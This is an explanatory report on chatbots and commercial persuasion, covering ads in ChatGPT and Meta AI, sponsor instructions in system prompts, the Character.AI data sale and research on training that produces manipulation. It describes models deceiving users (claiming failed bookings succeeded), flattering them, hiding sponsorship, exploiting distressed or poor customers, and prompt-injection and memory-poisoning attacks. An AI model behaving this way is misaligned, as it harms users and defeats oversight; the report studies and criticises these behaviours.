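The experiments involved little or no real money. The e-books cost between $2.99 and $10, the clothing budget was €15, and the choice in Werner and colleagues' experiment was hypothetical. The fund experiment dealt with a serious decision, but the fees and exchange rate imply that choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested the maximum only about 6 pence on average.

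A chatbot might have less influence over a $2,000 purchase. People usually take longer over one, read reviews and ask friends, and each step gives them a chance to find a better offer. Most also care more about the outcome than the e-book readers did, since most of those readers preferred a dollar to their book.

But expensive products are often complicated, and a buyer who can't judge a mortgage or a hearing aid may depend more on advice. The seller also has more to gain from each sale. The fund experiment gives some reason to doubt that competence protects buyers. Among people who had invested enough for the fund with the lower management fee to be the better one, 87.7 per cent chose correctly without advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, about 48 per cent did. Some people in this group may have followed a simple rule that happened to be right, such as picking the lower management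 fee, and would then have had little to say against a confident argument.

### Attached, lonely and under-age buyers

None of these experiments tested people who were already attached to the chatbot. Participants had been talking to it for only minutes when it began to recommend products. Some of them were surely lonely, but the researchers did not compare lonely people with others, and both the e-book experiment and the one by Tang and colleagues admitted only adults. No known study measures how much a chatbot can sell to people who are lonely, underage or attached to it. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) does cite a paper on the safety of chatbots for young consumers making purchase decisions.

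Attachment could strengthen the effect. In the e-book experiment, linking a book to the person's tastes was one of the tactics that predicted success, and a companion chatbot with months of past conversations could do this much better than a chatbot the user has just started using. Unlike a new shopping assistant, a companion could also draw on the user's trust and wish to please it.

Attachment could also make people more resistant. A user who knows a character well might notice at once when it starts to talk like a salesman, and might feel more betrayed than a stranger would. In the e-book experiment, learning about the promotion put people off their choice in every chat version, but the effect was not significant with the search page. Even a short conversation may therefore have created expectations that the sales talk violated. Someone who wants company may also have no interest in a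 product recommendation.

It is just as hard to predict from loneliness how far a chatbot can steer someone's purchases. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion chatbot or played word games. Those who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their dealings with others. This suggests that a chatbot affects some people more than others, but the trial measured social life, not purchases.

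Children have less experience of advertising than adults, and some may trust a chatbot's recommendation as they would a friend's. But they also have less money, and a parent often has to approve a payment. Children might therefore be easier to persuade even though they are less able to buy, and an experiment that counted only completed purchases would miss any persuasion that didn't lead to one.

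These arguments are all plausible, but several support opposite conclusions. We can't tell from them which influence is stronger, or whether the 61 per cent in the e-book experiment would become 80 or 40 with a companion that the user loved. A company that runs a companion app could find out by randomly assigning users to receive the same product recommendation from either their own character or an unfamiliar shopping assistant, then comparing sales. It would need the users' consent, and if it found a large effect, it would have little commercial reason to publish it.

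## How do general-purpose chatbots now handle advertising and sponsors?

Researchers played the sponsor in the shopping experiments, but ChatGPT has had real advertisers since 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the Free plan and the paid Go plan may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Other paid plans, such as Plus and Pro, have no advertisements.

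Free ChatGPT users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. If they then run out of messages, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid plan or the option to turn advertisements back on. OpenAI states the trade-off openly, but the banner appears just when the user wants to continue.

OpenAI's system chooses advertisements by reading the current conversation and weighing relevance, expected results and advertisers' bids. Advertisers can supply what OpenAI calls "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords their products suit. If personalisation is on, the system may also use past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. If it is off, advertisements are still matched to the current chat. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

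OpenAI forbids advertisements in many of the conversations where people are easiest to exploit. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar advertisements from chats that show grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The complaint against Replika alleges the opposite practice. OpenAI also bans advertisements for dating apps, adult companion apps, gambling and debt settlement, though approved American lenders may advertise personal loans.

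The policy protects people only when software detects their situation. If a widow asks for dinner recipes for one without saying why, her request looks like anyone else's. OpenAI also says that a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out advertisements. Advertisements couldn't appear in a chat she had yesterday about the funeral, but OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether that chat may influence the ones she sees today.

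### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose which posts and advertisements they see across its apps. It announced that this would begin on 16 December 2025 (Meta, 2025). Someone who chats about hiking might then see advertisements for boots on Instagram. Users can opt out only by not using the chatbot, according to MacRumors (2025), although they can limit advertisements on particular subjects. The change did not initially apply in Europe or the United Kingdom.

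Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. The list omits loneliness, bereavement and debt, so it covers vulnerable users less fully than OpenAI's does. Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, told The Record that Meta had found ways around broadly worded privacy promises before. Critics also worry about "proxy audiences", groups defined by an innocuous interest that correlates with a sensitive trait.

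When Fortune (2025) asked Meta about young people, the company replied that teenagers' Instagram accounts start with the strictest setting for sensitive content, which also covers interactions with its AI. The setting limits what Meta recommends to teenagers, but the reply doesn't establish that Meta keeps their chats out of ad targeting.

Meta (2026) says that Muse, a personal agent that can book travel and make purchases, doesn't share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse carried no advertisements at its launch in September, but that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If Meta took a commission on purchases, it would have a financial interest in what Muse recommends.

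TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that Google was experimenting with ads in Gemini and in its AI-generated search summaries when Meta announced this change. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay ad-free because a conversation with an AI should be a "place to think". It promoted this decision in Super Bowl commercials, so the promise also serves to market Claude to people who dislike ads.

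| Product | Where advertisements appear | Can advertisers alter the answer? | Data used for targeting | Minors and sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers and, in a test, during image generation | No, according to OpenAI | Current chat, general location and language; past chats and memories if personalisation is on | None for accounts identified as under 18; none in chats about health, politics or personal hardship |
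| Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram and other Meta apps | Not covered in Meta's announcement | Chats with Meta AI and activity on linked accounts | Seven excluded topics; stricter content settings for teenagers |
| Muse | Nowhere at launch | No advertisers at launch | Meta says its ad systems receive no conversations | No advertisements at launch |
| Claude | Nowhere | No advertisers | None | No advertisements for any user |

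Meta AI's entry may change, because Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers personalised advertisements inside Meta's AI products (Naidu, 2025, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*).

### Beside the answer or inside it

In ChatGPT, the language model writes the answer, and separate software chooses the advertisement displayed below it. The advertisement doesn't change the answer. By default, the model can't see the advertisement, so users who want to ask about it must first share it with the chatbot.

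A sponsor can also reach the user through the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the conversation begins. Suppose a travel site adds a line asking its chatbot to favour three airlines. The model then writes one reply that reflects both that line and the customer's question. The sponsor may influence which flight comes first, which drawback the chatbot mentions, or which alternative it leaves out. The e-book chatbots in the Princeton experiments received their sales instructions in much the same way.

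This influence is harder to see because there is no separate ad to label or ignore. Customers normally can't read the system prompt, and they have no unsponsored answer to compare. An investigator could ask the same question hundreds of times and find that the chatbot keeps recommending one airline, but the cause might be the model's training or the search results. The investigator would need to see the operator's instructions to determine the cause.

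A company's promise about its own app doesn't bind other businesses that use its model. Anthropic's Claude app can be free of advertisements while a shop that builds an assistant on Claude uses the system prompt to tell it to promote a sponsor. Whether the assistant does so depends partly on how the model responds to that instruction.

### How models treat a sponsor's instructions

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from seven families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) in seven situations where a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. They derived these situations from American advertising policy and the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of cooperative conversation: be truthful, give as much information as needed, be relevant and be clear.

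Most of the tests used the flight-booking site that Maier and colleagues later used, where the sponsored ticket costs about twice as much as a similar one. One version of the system prompt read, "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and randomized the sponsoring airlines so that a model's bias toward a brand wouldn't distort the results.

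Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The table shows results for four of the newer models. Ranges cover different customers and reasoning settings, and the table includes both figures where the paper gives conflicting ones.

| What the chatbot did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
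| Brought up a sponsored flight when the customer had asked to book another | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | 28–50% or 56–90% |
| Described that sponsored flight more favourably | 93–97% | 18–51% | 3–34% | 0–4% |
| Left out its price | 0% | 0–9% | 0% | 0% |
| Left out that it was sponsored | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Solved a maths problem, then promoted a study service | 47% | 0% | 31% or 39% | 25% |
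| Suggested a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Over 60% | 71% | Over 60% | 0–1% |

The rows on description, price and sponsorship count only the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements by any model about a flight's cost, duration or stops. On average, however, the models omitted the sponsorship in 65 per cent of these replies and the price in 21 per cent, mostly because of older or weaker models such as GPT-3.5.

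None of the four models was best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever disclosed that a flight was sponsored. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed sponsored flights hardest but also disclosed sponsorship most often, so an operator that checked only for disclosure would have preferred it.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models could have declined to promote sponsors, because the request was worded as a suggestion. Following instructions could still be a partial defense, since a site may legitimately promote its partners and a human travel agent with the same instructions might show the partner's flight first. That defense is weaker for the payday loans, because the models were told to promote lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit" and could have followed that instruction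 exactly without mentioning a lender.

### Richer and poorer customers

Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's apparent wealth through details such as occupation. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1 per cent of apparently well-off customers and 48.6 per cent of disadvantaged ones. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74 per cent of well-off customers, but the paper gives two conflicting figures for disadvantaged ones, 27 per cent and 0. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it to 80 per cent of disadvantaged customers. Letting the models reason before replying raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points but had no clear effect for disadvantaged ones.

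Rich customers hadn't agreed to be charged more, though it may seem harmless because an extra $700 hurts them less. In another test, some models treated poorer people worse. With reasoning on, Llama 4 Maverick interrupted 53 per cent of disadvantaged customers with a sponsored flight they hadn't requested, against 31 per cent of well-off customers. Wu and colleagues worry that people may pretend to be richer or poorer to get honest advice.

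To separate concern for the customer from concern for the company, the researchers gave the models exact figures for the customer's wealth and the site's commission. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

P is the probability of recommending the sponsored flight, c₁ the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. α is a model's baseline tendency to recommend sponsored flights, β its sensitivity to the customer's loss and γ its sensitivity to the company's commission. A customer who buys a $1,300 flight instead of a $600 one loses 35 per cent of their wealth if they have $2,000, but only 0.35 per cent if they have $200,000.

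Most models changed their recommendations depending on how much the customer would lose, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. The models seem to have been following an instruction more than pursuing the company's profit, although a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time can hardly recommend it more often when the commission rises. When customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4 per cent of the time.

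An operator might tell its chatbot to act only in the customer's interest. This helped with many models, but often only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini got worse, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time under that instruction. Operators therefore have to test the model they intend to use.

The study used simulated customers, and price was almost the only thing at stake. Newer models may behave differently. The study doesn't show that any real travel site or chatbot uses such instructions, and it didn't test the separate advertisements that OpenAI describes.

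### Does advertising pay for free access?

OpenAI justifies advertising by saying that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, that the Free and Go plans are expensive to run, and that advertisers can help pay for them. This is a serious argument, because someone who can't afford a subscription may well prefer a good chatbot with ads under its answers to a worse one without them. OpenAI also says that it doesn't optimise for the time people spend using ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

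Wu and colleagues reply that a chatbot with advertisements is likely to be substantially less useful than the same chatbot without them, so counting the people who gain access overstates the benefit. Their results support this when the sponsor appears in the answer itself, but much less when the advertisement appears below an unchanged answer. Even then, the burden falls on people with cheaper plans, who are presumably poorer on average.

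The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune that using chats to target ads probably gives Meta more reason to keep people talking.

There is also a commercial reason to doubt that advertisements will stay outside the answer. Persuasion worked much better than placement in the e-book experiment, so advertisers would presumably pay much more for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that platforms depend on good experiences to survive, and a company that sold persuasion would risk losing users who found out, though few of the readers in the e-book experiment did.

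### Intimate chats in a bankruptcy

Promises about data can also become harder to keep when a company runs out of money. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it put its platform up for sale, including what users had told its characters. The official who oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department asked for an ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (anoni.net community, 2026).

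In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the planned auction of Character.AI users' chats. They said it covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that they described the data as chat histories linked to profiles, IP addresses, and risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Character.AI argued that the policy allowed this kind of transfer. Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general objected that nothing in the terms required the buyer to protect the conversations.

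The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer to open the auction. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, after the judge made disclosure a condition, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It is to receive the brand, the apps, the AI models and the users' information. Disney bid a further $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai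 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that it was selling to a data buyer, and said the information was moving so that people could keep their characters and chat histories. It also said the buyer was committed to its privacy standards. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

The terms exclude under-18s' accounts and data, which meets a large part of the objection. But the exclusion can work only where Character.AI knows the user's age, and the roughly 19 million American accounts that remain may include 15-year-olds who signed up as adults. Adults benefit from continuity, since many would hate to lose a companion they had talked to for years. But a different company from the one they confided in will now decide how to earn back its $32 million.

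## Can training make a chatbot manipulative without anyone intending it?

Training can make a chatbot manipulative without anyone instructing it to be. Developers train models to earn good ratings, hold people's attention or sell things, and manipulation can help with all of these. If a travel site tells its chatbot to favour certain airlines, an investigator could find the written instruction, but manipulation learned in training requires no such instruction. Researchers have produced this kind of manipulation with simulated users. The evidence from real products is thinner, but it includes an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

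### How a chatbot learns from feedback

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and changes the model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many repetitions, the model produces whatever tends to score well, without anyone having to specify what that is.

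The score, or reward, can come from paid annotators or from users. A user's thumbs up, heart emoji, next message or purchase can serve as a reward, and these cost the company almost nothing to collect. Because users rate few replies, developers often train a second model to predict how users would react, and use its predictions as the score. If users give more thumbs up to flattering replies than to accurate ones, training will make the chatbot more flattering, even if the developer only wanted satisfied users.

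### Why it pays to treat a few users differently

Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's users are susceptible to manipulation. Honest replies get 60 thumbs up per 100 from susceptible and other users alike. Manipulative replies, such as praise for a terrible decision, get 90 per 100 from susceptible users but only 20 from the rest, who find them creepy.

Suppose the company instead rewards the chatbot for user spending. If the chatbot replies honestly, the average user spends $4 a month. If it pressures users, susceptible users spend $40 each, while the others average $1 because many of them leave. All these figures are invented.

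| How the chatbot behaves | Thumbs up per 100 replies | Monthly spending per user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0 | $4.00 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 21.4 | $1.78 |
| Manipulative only with the susceptible 2% | 60.6 | $4.72 |

The gain from targeting is the susceptible group's share multiplied by the extra reward per member, which gives 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 thumbs up, or 0.02 × $36 = $0.72. Manipulating everyone scores badly, so training would steer the model away from manipulation if it couldn't tell users apart. But a model that can identify susceptible users scores best by manipulating only them. The company would hardly notice its average rating rise from 60.0 to 60.6, but the score in conversations with susceptible users rises by half, so training strongly favours a change in the model's behaviour there.

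Even if a model rewarded for thumbs up recognised every susceptible user, it would lose more thumbs up than it gained if it mistakenly manipulated more than about 1.5 per cent of the other users. With spending as the reward, it could misjudge nearly a quarter of those other users and still gain overall, because a few heavy spenders can make up for many lost customers. The same calculation applies to time spent chatting, with minutes in place of dollars.

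### The experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this kind of targeting. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers trained the Llama model on those ratings over several rounds.

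The researchers first made all the simulated users easy to exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, a booking assistant hit an error that the customer couldn't see. Customers gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users confided urges, such as to return to drugs, and the model learned to encourage those urges because users rated such replies highly.

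The researchers then made most users in this second setting more sensible. Those who remained susceptible had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds did not say outright that the susceptible users were gullible.

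Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75 per cent of it. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage customers from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

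Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often missed the change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original because the tests didn't include the kind of user who set off the harmful behaviour. The model's written reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users that did not appear in its messages to them, although it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

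### Training a model to win sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a more directly commercial reward. They had two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers each compared two pitches for the same product and chose one, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the customers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

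The paper's headline result is a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. "Sales" means how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's, with 50 per cent as a tie. The two figures come from different versions of the training, as the results for Llama show.

| Training | Customers preferring its pitch to the untrained model's | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
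|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (a tie by definition) | 2.28% |
| On winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| On winning pitches and customers' comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The rise of 14 per cent therefore amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. It could be noise, because the untrained model's figure varied from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent over three runs of the automated check. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, because misrepresentation increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and type of simulated customer, although these comparisons are not fully independent. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while a trained one described "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description.

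El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 cases. But fewer than 3 per cent of its pitches misrepresented anything, according to the automated check, so most of its advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The Qwen model became more deceptive when trained on winning pitches, even though its sales hardly improved. Deception looks more like a by-product of this training than the reason for its success, which suggests that a company could remove much of the deception without losing many sales.

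### What happens when the users are real

Meta has trained chatbots on the reactions of real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart emoji as a reward, partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week. They trained a model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the predictions no weight in one, a small weight in another and a larger weight in the third.

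In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the largest weight received 28 per cent more hearts than the version with none. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. However, that version's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent, and its safety also declined. It became more cheerful and began to say goodbye at odd moments, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent.

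Meta's chatbot learned from real users to keep saying goodbye, a habit no one at the company wanted. The clingy farewells on companion apps are the opposite habit, but their origin is unknown. The same kind of training can shorten or prolong conversations, depending on what the developer rewards.

Meta has also trained its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger specifically to be engaging. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report that seven of the eight versions released after the launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest increase was 19.4 per cent, in activity among people who used the chatbots. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. The team did not use thumbs up directly as a reward, partly because people tend to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is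 common. It used predicted thumbs up only to help choose training examples.

Nie and colleagues monitored emojis, positive sentiment and preachiness, among other things, but reported no measure of emotional dependence or spending. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the extra activity came from better conversations or from users who found it harder to stop.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

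On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a comment in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, described any use of thumbs-up data as risky.

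Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but it did well on OpenAI's standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases.

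Users' approval is a poor safeguard against flattery because many people don't recognise it. In one experiment (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025), 24 people used a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Only seven noticed a difference and could describe it in terms related to sycophancy.

The episode confirms that a large company can accidentally release a chatbot with a harmful habit while its measurements of user satisfaction look fine. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Williams and colleagues' account. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. OpenAI also did not describe the model as singling out vulnerable people, and the model wasn't selling anything.

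### Do simulated users tell us about real ones?

Williams and colleagues' simulated users were crude. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging violence or theft, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users gave such ratings. That is plausible, given that OpenAI's test users liked a sycophantic model, but liking flattery is very different from rewarding a chatbot for recommending drugs.

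The model must also be able to learn from that minority's feedback. In the experiment it received plenty of clear ratings, whereas real users gave Meta AI a heart for only about one reply in a thousand. Still, Han and colleagues gathered 100,000 replies with hearts for their training data. If 2 per cent of users were susceptible and gave hearts at the average rate, about 2,000 of those replies would have gone to susceptible users. That might be enough for a model to learn a pattern, but we can't tell from the number alone whether it would.

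No known study has trained a chatbot on real purchases and then checked how it treats vulnerable customers. Meta or OpenAI could do much of this checking without exposing anyone to harm by giving a model the same messages before and after training, with and without a sentence revealing grief or debt, and comparing the replies.

### Measuring manipulation in released models

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, the newest from 2024, with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour. Three of the 14 also judged the replies. On average, the bad behaviour appeared in 48 per cent of replies, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

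The category most relevant to companion apps was "user retention", in which a chatbot tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. It appeared in 77 per cent of replies, against 13 per cent for sycophancy. The prompts invited these behaviours, so the figures don't show how often they occur in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues also say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but replies alone can't establish that anyone designed them that way.

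A newer test deals more directly with vulnerable customers. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. They first recorded which option a model recommended on its own, then told it to get the customer to choose the other. The customer might write "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or, for comparison, that money was not an issue.

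The researchers counted how often a model used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to choose the promoted option. Suppose the instruction raised this figure from 2 to 20 per cent for customers short of money, and from 1 to 9 per cent for the others. The increases would be 18 and 8 points, and the 10-point difference would show how much more the model targeted poorer customers.

Twelve of the 15 models targeted people who disclosed distress or money trouble. The effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble across the nine open-weight models, and 19.4 and 21.6 for Gemini-3.6-Flash. One model told a customer that they should take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund because things were so tight. The models did not target customers who said they had nobody to talk to any more than those who had someone, and they targeted well-informed customers more than those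 who admitted to knowing little.

The basic instruction named the option to promote but didn't mention the customer's weaknesses, so the models exploited those weaknesses without being told to. This doesn't prove that training on feedback taught them to do it, because they could also have learned it from sales talk in ordinary text. The behaviour isn't inevitable either, since GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the option it was told to, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers with money trouble less often than customers without it. The test covered single replies to invented customers and did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice.

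### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

A grieving man who pays $120 for a subscription he can't afford loses the same amount whether a manager ordered the chatbot's sales message or training produced it. Unintended manipulation may be harder to prevent than deliberate manipulation. A company can decide not to write a manipulative instruction, but the precautions that Williams and colleagues took during training often failed to stop their models from learning harmful behavior.

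Intent matters to the law because it can affect who is liable and how severe the penalty is. Some rules depend mainly on how a practice affects consumers, while others depend on what the company knew or was trying to achieve. A developer that didn't intend manipulation may not have foreseen it, or may have known of the risk and accepted it for the sake of higher engagement. OpenAI could plausibly say in April 2025 that its model's flattery had surprised it. A company that rewards a model for sales today, and never checks how it treats people in distress, would have a weaker excuse.

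Outsiders find intent hard to judge. Many commenters in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) believed that sycophancy was a deliberate business decision, whereas OpenAI calls sycophancy in its own chatbot a mistake. Jiang and colleagues trained software to tell from a conversation whether a chatbot was exploiting a customer's situation, and it was right about 83 per cent of the time. But when the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal, software trained only on open sales goals did barely better than chance at telling whether the business had set a goal. Training the software on examples of hidden goals helped considerably.

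A regulator who wants to establish intent will need the company's records as well as the chatbot's conversations. Even without an instruction to manipulate anyone, the records can show which behaviour the company rewarded, what its tests found and whether it released the model anyway.

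## What can an attacker do with a hacked chatbot?

An attacker can change what a chatbot tells its users, for instance so that it recommends the attacker's products, or steal what users have told it, to sell or use for blackmail. Some of these attacks don't involve breaking into anything, because chatbots read web pages and emails that anyone can write. If an outsider has tampered with a chatbot, the company's records of what it rewarded in training may not explain the chatbot's behaviour.

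The table grades each attack by the best evidence for it. An attack is "observed" if someone has found it in real use, "demonstrated" if researchers have made it work in a test, and "hypothetical" if neither has happened.

| Attack | What the attacker gains | What the user would see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Sales, or data that the chatbot can reach | A normal-looking answer that favours a product | Attempts observed; success demonstrated |
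| Memory poisoning | Recommendations that recur for weeks or months | The same, plus a false entry in the memory settings | Attempts observed; success demonstrated |
| Tampered system prompt, request or model | Hidden advertising | A familiar chatbot that recommends odd websites or products | Demonstrated |
| Malicious custom chatbot | Personal data | A friendly chatbot that asks a lot of questions | Demonstrated |
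| Stolen account | Private chats and in-app currency | Missing coins, or perhaps nothing | Leaked login tokens observed; theft hypothetical |
| Breached chat database | Material for extortion | Nothing, until a threat or a news report arrives | Breaches observed; extortion reported on unclear evidence |
| Fake messages from a companion | Payments or personal data | A request from a character they trust | Hypothetical, though a security firm found a flaw that would allow it |

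### Instructions behind a "summarise" button

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise a review of hearing aids, and the page contains a hidden instruction for chatbots to praise one brand. The assistant may follow it as if she had written it. This is called prompt injection, and its effect usually ends with the conversation. In memory poisoning, the hidden text instead causes the assistant to save a note that she prefers the brand, which it may use when she asks about hearing aids a month later.

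Ordinary businesses have already tried to plant instructions in people's chatbots. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different such prompts from 31 real businesses, one of which sold security products. The businesses came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The most aggressive prompts were written to put whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Free tools make these buttons easy to add, which helps explain why so many companies had one.

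A planted memory is stored in one person's settings, where the assistant treats it as that person's own wish. Rivals can't see it and compete against it, as they can with a public search ranking. The companies that plant these memories may still see the practice as a new version of search-engine optimisation, in which websites try to rank higher in search results.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the entry, or whether anyone bought anything as a result. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its stories of harm, such as a small business that collapses after a poisoned assistant recommends cryptocurrency, are illustrations.

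### How often does a planted memory work?

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole attack with simulated users. The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it, so the chance of success is the product of the three probabilities. In a made-up example, an assistant that stores 95 per cent of false memories, retrieves 80 per cent of those and acts on 75 per cent of the ones it retrieves would do what the attacker wants 57 per cent of the time.

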